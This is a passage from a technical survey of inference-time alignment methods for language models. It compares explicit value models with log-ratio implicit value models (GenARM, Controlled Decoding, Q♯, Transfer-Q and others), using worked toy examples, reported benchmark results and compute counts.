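*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) clarifies the role of this condition. It takes any two language models, π and π_ref, and defines the reward of a response as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The running sum of this reward's per-token terms over a prefix is then exactly the soft-optimal value, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward / β) over completions of the prefix sampled from π_ref.

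By definition, exp(reward / β) is the tuned policy's probability of the whole response divided by the reference policy's. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the prefix, which is the same for all endings, and a ratio for the ending. Averaging the ending's ratio over the reference policy cancels the reference probabilities and leaves the sum of the tuned policy's probabilities for all endings, which is 1. The average of exp(reward / β) over all endings is therefore the prefix's ratio.

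Every pair of policies is therefore a perfect value model for some reward, though not necessarily the intended one. If training in the toy case stopped when the probability of "moving" had risen from 0.30 to 0.40, β times its log-ratio would be 0.14 instead of 0.31. The sign would be right, but a decoder using it would steer too weakly. An untrained pair gives no guidance. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a policy's own log-ratio to score its steps during reinforcement learning. These scores start at zero because the policy and its reference begin as the same model.

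The general result also allows training without preference pairs. Yuan and colleagues apply a cross-entropy loss to single responses, which raises the log-ratio for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. For tasks with partial success, *AgentRM* (2025) fits the log-ratio to a numerical progress score using squared error.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several different losses on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They used the resulting log-ratios to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by three other models, scoring each solution by its weakest step. They also had each tuned policy solve problems itself; before this training, the model solved 45.2% of them.

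| Training loss | Accuracy when picking solutions | Accuracy when solving alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA (a related preference loss) | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO (a loss for unpaired responses) | 45.7% | 46.6% |

The tuned policy that was best at scoring solutions was the worst at solving problems itself. This can happen because picking a solution only requires the log-ratio to be right for texts that ordinary models write, which the training data covered, while a policy that writes alone can drift into text that no training example resembles. The result therefore need not conflict with the condition that the tuned policy be near the optimum, even though an optimal policy should solve problems well. Tokenwise guidance falls between these two cases. The base model keeps the text similar to the training data, but the decoder uses the log-ratio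 of every candidate token, including many that never followed a similar prefix in training.

### A reward model without a reference policy

Using a log-ratio means running two models besides the base model. Yuan and colleagues left out the reference policy, both in DPO training and when scoring, and the average accuracy stayed at about 50%. They note that this works when the starting model has already had preference training. Even before the extra training, the starting model's log-probabilities alone picked solutions with an average accuracy of 45.8%.

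Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, built a decoding method on scores of this kind. Their autoregressive reward model is a language model π_r, and it scores a response by its log-probability:

r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_r(yₜ | hₜ₋₁),

where hₜ₋₁ is the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens. Training uses preference pairs and the loss

−log σ(β_r · log π_r(y_w | x) − β_r · log π_r(y_l | x)),

where β_r is a scaling factor. This is the DPO loss without the reference policy. During decoding, each token has the probability

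π(z | h) ∝ π_base(z | h) · π_r(z | h)^(1/β).

One pass through each model scores the whole vocabulary. GenARM falls between explicit and implicit value models. It has the form of a policy, like an implicit value model, but developers train it only as a scorer and subtract nothing from its output. We can also view it as an implicit value model whose reference policy gives every token the same probability. Because that probability is constant at each step, it cancels when the decoder normalises.

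Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can express every reward, up to a constant for each prompt, even though log-probabilities are never positive and their exponentials must add up to one. Given any reward r, they subtract log Σ_y exp(r(x, y)), where the sum runs over all responses. The exponentials of the new scores add up to one, so the scores are the log-probabilities of some distribution. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The distribution is unique because two candidates could differ only by a constant factor for each prompt, and that factor must be 1 since both add up to one.

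The theorem is about whole responses, but the decoder picks one token at a time. In the toy case, exp(r) is 2.72 for each praising review and 1 for each of the others. Dividing by the total of 7.44 gives a perfect π_r, which assigns 0.37 to each praising review and 0.13 to each of the others. Each first word begins one praising review and one other, so π_r gives 0.5 to both "long" and "moving". The decoder therefore leaves the base model's preference for "long" at 70%, even though "moving" is far more likely to lead to praise. It does shift the endings toward praise, which raises the share of praise from 41% to 75%, but the target distribution has 84%.

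The error arises because this π_r treats all endings alike, however unlikely the base model is to write them. A log-ratio avoids the error in the toy case because the reference policy supplies the missing probabilities. Unlike this ideal distribution, the π_r that Xu and colleagues use is fine-tuned from a language model, so it starts with some knowledge of which endings are likely. To interpret log π_r as an advantage, they must also assume that annotators judge responses by how far the choices in them fall short of the best available ones, not by total reward.

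### How well does GenARM work?

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on the HH dialogues with a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B as the base model. They trained π_r from the same model and, for comparison, tuned another copy with DPO. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, and the times are for generating 128 tokens on one graphics card.

| Method | Score against DPO | Seconds |
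|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 51.4% | 7.3 |
| CARDS | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| Transfer-Q | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| ARGS | 26.9% | 7.7 |

CARDS and Transfer-Q, like ARGS, use a reward model trained only on finished responses. CARDS samples short segments and keeps those that score well. Transfer-Q takes ten candidate tokens, extends each by 20 tokens and scores the results, so it takes almost 18 times as long as GenARM.

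GenARM and DPO performed about equally, since a lead of 1.4 points over 300 prompts is well within chance. GenARM's lead over ARGS is much larger, and it scored 69.4% in a direct comparison between the two. Both of these methods used a 7B reward model, so the difference supports training a model to produce token-level scores. This training took only slightly longer, at 12,162 seconds compared with 11,722 for an ordinary reward model. The experiment doesn't show whether subtracting a reference policy would have helped, because Xu and colleagues used the DPO model as a baseline, not to guide decoding.

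In later tests, GenARM's kind of reward model sometimes made the base model's results worse. *TARo* (Rai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on correct and incorrect steps in maths solutions and gave it the same weight as the base model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.0% to 49.2%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With Qwen 2.5 3B as the base and a reward model of only 0.5B parameters, even maths accuracy fell, from 60.8% to 56.4%.

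The small reward model solved 24.2% of the problems alone. Its log-probabilities presumably brought its general weaknesses into the mixture along with what it had learned about maths steps. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the untuned small model is meant to remove the weaknesses the two small models share, but Rai and colleagues did not test this. They instead trained a small network that takes both models' scores at every step and sets the weight for the next token. This raised the Qwen model's maths accuracy to 64.8%. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 21.6%, better than GenARM's 18.9% but far below the unsteered model's 33.6%.

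### Several preferences at once

A user may want an answer to be both helpful and harmless, but care more about one than the other. GenARM uses a separate reward model for each preference and adds their log-probabilities, weighted by the user's priorities. This let Xu and colleagues change the balance without retraining. But each added preference requires running another model, and models trained separately may pull the text in conflicting directions.

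*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces these models with a single one that takes the user's preference weights as an input. The weights control a small matrix inside a low-rank update, a compact set of changes to a frozen language model. Each training step draws random preference weights, computes GenARM's loss for every preference and sums the losses using those weights. The model learns the trade-offs during training, so the decoder doesn't have to combine separate scores.

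PARM still has separate parameters for each preference, and *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) argues that these can interfere with one another. Its model computes one set of features for all preferences, then scales and shifts them according to the user's weights. For each pair, it also trains on an overall preference label that depends on the weights.

Both papers report tests in which a 7B reward model steers Alpaca 7B towards helpful and harmless answers. Hypervolume measures how large a range of good trade-offs a method covers. Weight match is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its requested weight, averaged over all settings. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

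| Method | Hypervolume (Lin and colleagues) | Weight match (Lin and colleagues) | Hypervolume (Xie and colleagues) | Weight match (Xie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |

The methods rank in the same order in both papers, but GenARM's weight match more than doubles between them, so the numbers are comparable only within a paper. Xie and colleagues used reward models both to label the training pairs and to score the results, so the scores measure how well each method reproduces those models' judgements. Most of UniARM's gain comes from its architecture, since its hypervolume was still 123.5 without the overall preference label.

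In tests by Xie and colleagues with three preferences, generating 128 tokens took 18.6 seconds with GenARM and 8.7 seconds with either PARM or UniARM. PARM and UniARM also had a third as many trainable parameters as GenARM. Both keep GenARM's rule for choosing the next token, so they also have no reference policy to correct for unlikely endings.

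## Do the two kinds estimate the same quantity?

The two kinds usually estimate different quantities, although papers write V∗ for both. In Controlled Decoding, Mudgal and colleagues use the symbol for the base-policy value, which is the average reward when the base model finishes the response without steering. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the soft-optimal value, whose changes appear in the log-ratios of an optimal tuned policy. A reader could easily take Controlled Decoding's value model for an estimate of the optimum, because a star usually marks the best attainable value in reinforcement learning.

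When the base model is also the reference policy and the reward comes at the end, both quantities are averages over the same endings:

base-policy value of h = E[r(x, y)]

soft-optimal value of h = β · log E[exp(r(x, y) / β)]

Here E is the average over the responses y that the reference policy generates after the prefix h. The exponential gives extra weight to the responses with the highest rewards, so the soft-optimal value is higher than the average reward unless all responses have the same reward.

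Steering by the soft-optimal value reproduces the target distribution. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves this by adding up the target probabilities of all responses that share a prefix and next token.

The gap between the two quantities depends on β. *DecompRL* (2026) points out that the second formula approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the maximum as β nears zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that this maximum covers only tokens with nonzero probability under the reference policy.

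### A safe token and a risky one

Suppose the reference policy continues a prefix with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. Every response that continues with A earns a reward of 1. After B, the reference policy writes an ending worth 4 with probability 0.2 and an ending worth 0 otherwise. Let β and λ both be 1.

The base-policy values are 1.0 for A and 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 for B. Tokenwise guidance multiplies each token's probability by exp(value), which gives 1.36 for A and 1.11 for B. After normalisation, the decoder picks A 55% of the time.

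The soft-optimal value of A is also 1.0, because its reward is certain. For B it is log(0.2 · exp(4) + 0.8) = log(11.72) = 2.46. The weights are now 1.36 and 5.86, so the optimal policy picks A only 19% of the time.

The optimal policy favors B because it can also steer the ending. After B, it picks the ending worth 4 with probability 0.93, for an average reward of 3.73. Subtracting the KL penalty of 1.27 for this steering leaves 2.46.

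A perfectly tuned policy would contain this information in its log-ratios, which are log(0.188 / 0.5) = −0.98 for A and log(0.812 / 0.5) = 0.48 for B. Each log-ratio is the token's soft-optimal value minus the prefix's. B's value is therefore 1.46 higher than A's, but we need one known value to calculate the others. A always earns 1, so the prefix has a value of 1 + 0.98 = 1.98 and B has a value of 1.98 + 0.48 = 2.46. The base-policy values, 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, rank the tokens in the opposite order.

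The disagreement shrinks as β grows. At β = 10, B has a soft-optimal value of 0.94, so both quantities favour A. The soft-optimal values change order at a β of about 7.1. For large β, the soft-optimal value exceeds the average reward by roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β, so the two quantities differ most where the endings' rewards vary most.

### When every reward is 0 or 1

For many tasks a response either succeeds or fails. The base-policy value is then the probability p that the base model succeeds from the prefix, as *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) notes for safe and unsafe responses. The soft-optimal value becomes

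β · log(1 + p · (exp(1/β) − 1)).

This rises whenever p rises, so both quantities rank tokens in the same order. A conflict like the one between A and B can occur only when the reward has at least three levels.

The two quantities still give tokens different weights. With β = 0.1 and a matching guidance strength of λ = 10, guidance by the base-policy value multiplies a token's probability by exp(10p), while the optimal policy multiplies it by about 1 + 22,025p. The table compares the weights of two tokens when the second is twice as likely to lead to success.

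| Success probabilities | Relative weight of the second token, base-policy value | Relative weight of the second token, soft-optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 40% and 80% | 55 | 2.0 |

Guidance by the base-policy value depends on the difference between the success probabilities, whereas the optimal policy depends almost entirely on their ratio when β is this small. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches FUDGE's rule, which multiplies each token's probability by its chance of success.

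Under very strong guidance, this changes how far the decoder departs from the reference policy. In the film example, both rules then produce only positive reviews. The optimal policy produces "long but gripping" 34% of the time and "moving throughout" 66%, with a KL divergence of 0.89 from the reference policy. Guidance by the base-policy value always produces "moving throughout", which earns the same reward with a higher KL divergence of 1.31.

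For success-or-failure tasks, a developer who has trained a model to predict p doesn't need to train another to get the soft-optimal value, because the decoder can put p into the formula with any β. For other rewards, the average isn't enough, because two partial responses with the same average reward can have very different chances of a high reward.

### In what sense is Controlled Decoding optimal?

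Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is the unique solution to a problem about one token. With V as the base-policy value, the tokenwise objective for a prefix h is

λ · (Σ_z π(z | h) · V(h, z) − V(h)) − KL(π(· | h) ‖ π_ref(· | h)).

The first part is the rise in expected reward if π picks the next token and the base model writes everything after it. The KL term compares the two policies' probabilities for that token only. The objective is concave in π, and its single maximum is at

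π(z | h) ∝ π_ref(z | h) · exp(λ · V(h, z)).

In the example, picking A 55% of the time gives this objective a value of 0.005, barely better than the 0 for not steering. Picking A 19% of the time, which is optimal for whole responses, gives −0.27. That policy would therefore be worse than not steering if the base model wrote the ending alone.

But the decoder also steers the ending. Over the whole response, guidance by the base-policy value achieves an average reward minus KL penalty of 1.65, compared with 1.98 for the optimal policy. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response objective used in RLHF and DPO. They still evaluate Controlled Decoding by whole-response reward and KL divergence, and note that this comparison favours methods such as PPO and DPO, which optimise that trade-off directly.

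Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Q♯* with a choice between two branches. The first always earns 0.1, and the second, under the base policy, earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The base-policy values are therefore 0.1 and 0.05, so as λ grows the decoder settles on the first branch and earns 0.1, whereas the optimal policy settles on the second branch and earns 1 as β approaches zero.

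Zhou and colleagues add that Controlled Decoding can also be further from the reference policy than the optimal policy is, if the reference policy rarely takes the first branch. Their calculation counts only the choice of branch, but the optimal policy must also pick an ending with a probability of 0.05, which adds log 20, or about 3, to its KL divergence. The first branch would therefore have to be more than 20 times rarer than the second.

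### Value Augmented Sampling

*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) also targets the base-policy value. The resulting rule doesn't solve the whole-response problem, although the paper presents it as the solution. In the example with A and B, the optimal policy for β = 1 picks A 19% of the time, but this rule picks A at least half the time for every positive λ.

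Their derivation starts from the exact identity that a new policy's gain in average reward over the base model is the sum of its base-policy advantages at the prefixes it visits. It then optimises the choice at one step in isolation, which leaves out how that choice affects which prefixes come later and what the decoder can gain there. After B, for example, steering the ending raises the average reward from 0.8 to 3.73, and the one-step calculation doesn't include this gain.

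Han and colleagues train their value model much as Controlled Decoding does, except that each training target blends the final reward with the value model's own predictions for later prefixes. During decoding, the value model scores only the most likely tokens, and the rest get the average of those scores.

Despite the theoretical gap, the method did well in their tests. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to PPO's in 60% of comparisons and to best-of-128's in 49%, and it needed at most a sixth of the computation that best-of-128 did. On the HH dialogues, it won 55% of comparisons with DPO. It also outperformed ILQL, an older method that aims for the highest attainable reward and ignores the KL penalty. Evidently, a target that allows for later steering doesn't guarantee better guidance if the value model learns it badly.

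How accurately the value model learns its own target also matters. Han and colleagues tested this by generating ten endings for each unfinished response and averaging their rewards. When they increased the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the value model's squared error against these averages fell from 0.85 to 0.68, and the reward of the steered text rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

Base-policy values for several rewards add up, which is a practical advantage. Han and colleagues used this to improve three qualities of a summary at once with separately trained value models. Soft-optimal values don't add up. If we count the reward in the example twice, B's base-policy value doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, but its soft-optimal value more than doubles, from 2.46 to 6.39.

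### Aiming beyond the base-policy value

An explicit value model can account for later steering, but researchers define its target differently. In the example, A is worth 1 under every definition, while the value of B varies. The table shows the result when a decoder uses each value to choose between A and B, with λ = 1. In every steered row, the decoder handles the ending the same way, because the value of a finished response is its reward.

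| Value used for guidance | Value of B | Chance of picking A | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Base-policy value | 0.80 | 55% | 2.23 | 1.65 |
| Soft-optimal value | 2.46 | 19% | 3.21 | 1.98 |
| Average reward under the optimal policy | 3.73 | 6% | 3.56 | 1.91 |
| Highest attainable reward | 4.00 | 5% | 3.60 | 1.89 |

The last two values leave out the KL penalty for steering the ending, so they overestimate B. The decoder then earns more reward but moves too far from the reference policy. In this example, the overestimates do less harm than the base-policy value's underestimate.

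### Q♯ targets the soft-optimal value

The soft-optimal value depends only on the rewards the reference policy would earn from a prefix, so Zhou and colleagues' value model predicts the whole distribution of those rewards. For maths problems this is a single probability of a correct answer, and for other rewards it can be a histogram. The decoder computes the average of exp(r / β) from the prediction, so one value model works for many settings of β. A tuned policy's log-ratios reflect the β used in training, and rescaling them may not give the optimal policy for another β. In the A/B example, doubling the log-ratios lowers the chance of A to 5%, but the optimal policy for β = 0.5 picks A only 1% of the time.

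The guided model writes each training response up to a randomly chosen point, and the reference policy finishes it alone. Training uses only the prefixes that end after the switch, with the final reward as the label. The value model therefore learns about the kind of text that guided decoding produces, but its labels still come from the reference policy's endings. The quantity it estimates stays the same from round to round, unlike in PPO, where it changes with the policy.

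Zhou and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter value model. They compared Q♯ with guidance by the base-policy value on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| Test and base model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, base-policy value | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, base-policy value | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
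| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ is only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate, but its KL divergence is less than half as large in every row. We would expect this with rewards of 0 or 1, because the two values then rank tokens in the same order but give them different weights. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance on GSM8K, the base-policy method's KL divergence grew quickly, and its accuracy eventually fell below the unsteered model's.

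Part of Q♯'s lead may come from how it trains the value model. Replacing squared error with the distributional loss raised validation accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. A second round of data collection added another 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. These gains are about as large as Q♯'s lead in the table, so the accuracy results don't isolate the effect of the target.

In another test, the model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. Ordinary training had taught it to choose the first step at random. Both Q♯ and Controlled Decoding made it nearly perfectly accurate. Success is again all or nothing, and the base-policy value is enough to identify the right first step.

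*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) presents another explicit method with the same target as Q♯. It trains "twist functions", which play the same role as soft-optimal values. A sampler develops many unfinished texts in parallel and uses these functions to help select which ones to continue.

### Transfer-Q targets the highest attainable reward

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, define their target as the highest average reward that any policy could earn after a given token, without a KL penalty. For B, this is 4. To estimate it, they let an existing tuned policy, such as a DPO model, complete the response after each of ten candidate tokens, and score the results with a reward model. The estimate is therefore the average reward of that policy's endings. If the policy were perfectly tuned for β = 1, the estimate for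 B would be 3.73.

The KL penalty appears in a later step, where the decoder weighs the estimates against the tuned policy's next-token probabilities. Transfer-Q therefore steers an already tuned model, so the tuning and the guidance push in the same direction. In the example, the chance of picking A would fall to 1.5%.

The available tuned policy may have learned a different reward from the one the operator wants. In that case, Chakraborty and colleagues recover the learned reward from the log-ratio and reweight the policy's endings by exp((wanted reward − learned reward) / β), up to a constant. This uses an implicit value to correct an estimate that comes from explicit scores.

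In the Transfer-Q experiments, GPT-4 rated Transfer-Q at least as good as Controlled Decoding in 65% to 67% of comparisons, and at least as good as DPO in 70% to 77%. But the code for Controlled Decoding was unavailable, so the experiments used an approximate version without a trained value module. The result against DPO also conflicts with the GenARM experiments, where DPO did clearly better than Transfer-Q. The GenARM experiments used much shorter continuations and counted ties differently, which may explain some of the difference.

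### Evolutionary Guided Decoding retrains on guided responses

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, define V∗ in yet another way, as the average reward when the optimal policy finishes the response. They don't subtract a KL penalty. Since nobody has the optimal policy, they approach it in rounds. (An earlier version of the paper, *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (2025), has the same approach under a different name.)

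1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the base model and score them with a reward model.
2. Train the value model on these responses with the CD-FUDGE loss.
3. Use the value model to guide the base model with λ = 2, and sample new responses.
4. Score these responses and train the value model on them in the same way.

The first round estimates the base-policy value. In the second, the guided model also generates the endings, so the value model estimates the guided model's expected reward. Q♯ avoids this shift by using the reference policy to finish each response. In the A/B example, a decoder guided with λ = 2 would choose the ending worth 4 after B 99.9% of the time. The second round would raise the value of B from 0.8 to 3.99. This would correct the ranking, but 3.99 is above the soft-optimal value.

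Liu and colleagues tested the value models with a form of chunk-level search that keeps several unfinished responses at once. The table gives average rewards on 300 prompts for each task.

| Value model | Reddit summaries | HH dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding, first round only | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Evolutionary Guided Decoding, both rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

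Retraining on guided responses raised the reward much more on the dialogues than on the summaries, where it added only 0.05. A third round raised the dialogue reward only slightly, to 3.15. These scores come from the reward models that also labelled the training data, so they could partly reflect those models' mistakes. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared each method's dialogue responses with the base model's. The full method won 77.5% of the time, DPO 72.5% and Value Augmented Sampling 68.5%.

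The extra samples and the second round increase the computation needed for training. Liu and colleagues estimate that it takes eight times as much as Value Augmented Sampling, but half as much as DPO.

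## How does each kind change which tokens are chosen?

In tokenwise guidance, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token z after a prefix h by a factor. It then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. Liu and colleagues, who used both kinds of value model on the film reviews, set out a rule for each:

explicit: π(z | h) ∝ π_base(z | h) · exp(λ · V(h, z))

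implicit: π(z | h) ∝ π_base(z | h) · (π_tuned(z | h) / π_ref(z | h))^λ

Raising the ratio to the power λ is the same as taking exp(λ · log-ratio), so both rules add λ times a value signal to the base model's log-probability and differ only in where that signal comes from.

### One step in numbers

Suppose the prefix is "The acting was" and only three tokens can follow. All the numbers are invented.

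| | "flat" | "superb" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Explicit value | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Factor at λ = 1, exp(value) | 1.22 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| **Explicit guidance, λ = 1** | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| **Explicit guidance, λ = 2** | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Tuned probability | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Factor at λ = 1, tuned / reference | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
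| **Implicit guidance, λ = 1** | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| **Implicit guidance, λ = 2** | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

With explicit guidance, "fine" has a higher value than "flat" but still loses a little probability. A token gains probability only if its factor is above the average of all tokens' factors, weighted by their base probabilities. At λ = 1, that average is 1.71, and the factor for "fine" is 1.65.

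Implicit guidance transfers the change that tuning made, not the tuned policy's probabilities. Tuning cut the probability of "fine" from 0.25 to 0.10, so guidance cuts the base model's probability from 0.10 to 0.04, even though it already matched the tuned policy's. If the base model were also the reference policy, their probabilities would cancel at λ = 1 and the decoder would reproduce the tuned policy exactly, so the operator could run the tuned policy alone. The log-ratio is useful when the base model differs from the reference policy, or when λ differs from 1.

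The same λ can give different amounts of steering in the two rules. For a perfectly tuned policy, the log-ratio is the change in soft-optimal value divided by β, so it already includes a guidance strength of 1/β. Liu and colleagues trained their small film-review policy with β = 0.1. If that policy were optimal, λ = 1 on its log-ratio would be equivalent to λ = 10 on the value.

The decoder can sample from the new probabilities or take the most likely token. *Merge and Guide* uses the same two rules and takes the most likely token, so guidance has no effect until it changes which token is most likely. In the example, "superb" overtakes "flat" at λ = 0.87 with the explicit values and at λ = 0.5 with the log-ratios. With sampling, how often each token is chosen would change gradually as λ rises.

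### Shared constants and unscored tokens

Adding 10 to all three explicit values would multiply each factor, and therefore their total, by exp(10λ), so the probabilities would stay the same. The decoder can therefore use V(h, z) without subtracting the value of the prefix. For the same reason, a value model that overrates every continuation of a prefix by the same amount doesn't change the token probabilities in tokenwise guidance.

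This holds only if every token the decoder might pick receives a value. Scalar value models usually score just the k most likely tokens, and FUDGE drops all but the top 200. If a decoder kept the unscored tokens at their base weight, it would in effect give them a value of zero, and adding 10 to the scored tokens' values would leave the others with almost no chance of being picked. Value Augmented Sampling avoids this by giving unscored tokens the average score.

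Dropping tokens also has a drawback, because a dropped token can't be chosen whatever its value. With k = 2, for example, "fine" could never follow "The acting was". Yang and Klein give this cut-off as one reason why FUDGE can't guarantee the desired attribute, although they found that 200 candidates worked well in practice. A vocabulary-sized head or a log-ratio scores every token at once, so neither needs the cut-off to save computation.

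### Blockwise best-of-K

The decoder can also leave the token probabilities alone and choose between longer pieces of text. Mudgal and colleagues do this with a procedure they call blockwise best-of-K:

1. Sample K continuations of M tokens each from the base model, all starting from the current prefix.
2. Score the prefix plus each continuation with the value model.
3. Append the highest-scoring continuation to the prefix and discard the others.
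4. Repeat until an accepted continuation ends the response.

When one block covers the whole response, the method is ordinary best-of-N sampling. Shorter blocks let the decoder drop a poor start early and let the user see text after every M tokens. For the same K, the base model generates about the same number of tokens whether the blocks are short or long.

Shorter blocks also allow a smaller K. Choosing the best of K samples moves the output away from the base model by a KL divergence of at most log K − (K − 1)/K, and Mudgal and colleagues add up this bound over the blocks. The bound is 0.96 for K = 6 and 2.93 for K = 50, so three blocks with K = 6 can move the text about as far as one choice among 50 full responses. When they used response length as the reward, K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence.

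On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, shorter blocks (smaller M) generally gave a lower win rate at a given KL divergence. Continuations presumably differ less after only a few tokens, so errors in the value model have more influence on the choice. Mudgal and colleagues didn't test blocks longer than 32 tokens because the savings over best-of-N would disappear. Blockwise guidance matched best-of-N when the reward was response length, but did worse on this task, where the reward is harder to predict.

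### Chunk-level beam search

Blockwise best-of-K keeps only one prefix after every block. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a chunk-level beam search, which keeps several unfinished responses. Its settings are the beam width W, the number of successors K and the chunk length L.

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Sample K continuations of L tokens from the base model for each unfinished response. This gives W · K candidates.
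3. Score the full text of each candidate so far.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores, including any that are already finished.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all W responses are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

A beam width of 1 gives blockwise best-of-K. Trying every possible next token with L = 1 gives ordinary token-level beam search.

Either kind of value model can supply the score in step 3. An explicit value model reads the text and outputs V(h). An implicit one adds up the log-ratios of all the response tokens so far:

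score(h) = Σₜ log(π_tuned(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | hₜ₋₁)).

The sum of log-ratios has to cover the whole response so far, because the candidates can have different earlier chunks. Suppose one candidate has log-ratios that add up to 0.9 in its first chunk and 0.1 in its second, while another has 0.2 and 0.6. The second candidate scores higher on the latest chunk, but the first has the higher total, 1.0 compared with 0.8. In blockwise best-of-K, the latest chunk would be enough to rank the candidates, since they all share everything before it.

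For an optimal tuned policy, the running sum measures each text's value relative to the same prompt. The search can therefore compare sums across branches, even between a short, finished answer and a longer, unfinished one.

Zhou and colleagues use this to answer a common criticism of beam search, that it favours texts that have collected reward early over texts with better prospects. Here the total already estimates the prospects. But the argument assumes that the policy is well tuned and that the rest of the response will be as good as that policy would make it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not reach the estimated value. The base model writes the continuations, and the search can only choose among the ones sampled.

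Sampling also limits how far the text departs from the base model, since the base model writes every chunk unaided. The decoder therefore doesn't need a separate KL penalty. Raising W · K or shortening the chunks strengthens the steering but increases the computation and the risk of reward over-optimisation.

The best settings depend on the task. With 16 candidates per round, Zhou and colleagues got the best film reviews from W = 1 and K = 16, and the best summaries of Reddit posts from W = 8 and K = 2. Short chunks worked best for the reviews and chunks of intermediate length for the summaries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the score of a partial text predicts the final reward more reliably for sentiment than for summarization, so the search can safely commit to one branch when writing reviews, while summaries benefit from keeping alternatives open.

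A decoder can also combine chunk-level search with token-by-token guidance. It samples each chunk from steered probabilities, then ranks the finished chunks. Liu and colleagues use a log-ratio to steer the tokens and an explicit value model to rank the chunks.

### Counting the work

The table shows the number of model runs needed for a 120-token response. The scalar model scores ten candidates per token, and chunk-level search uses W = 2, K = 2 and L = 30.

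| Method | Tokens the base model writes | Value-model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 120 | 0 |
| Tokenwise, scalar explicit model | 120 | 1,200 |
| Tokenwise, vocabulary-sized head | 120 | 120 |
| Tokenwise, log-ratio | 120 | 240 |
| Chunk-level search, explicit model | 480 | 16 |
| Chunk-level search, log-ratio | 480 | 32 |

The log-ratio needs two evaluations per token, one by the tuned policy and one by the reference policy. GenARM's reward model doesn't use a reference policy, so it needs only one evaluation per token. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same design to steer models that answer questions about images, and gives the single evaluation as its main advantage over methods that complete a response for every candidate.

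These counts don't translate directly into time, because a graphics card can evaluate ten candidates together, and an evaluation at the end of a chunk processes all 30 new tokens in parallel. This may explain why two of the earlier timing results look so different. Rashid and colleagues found that scalar value models took about six times as long per summary as a vocabulary-sized head. In the GenARM tests, ARGS took only slightly longer than GenARM (7.7 seconds versus 7.3), although ARGS scores several candidates for each token.

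Guiding models also add computation roughly in proportion to their number of parameters. Two guiding models as large as the base model triple the computation per token, while two 7B models add only about 20% to that of a 70B base model. The base and guiding models must all fit in memory.

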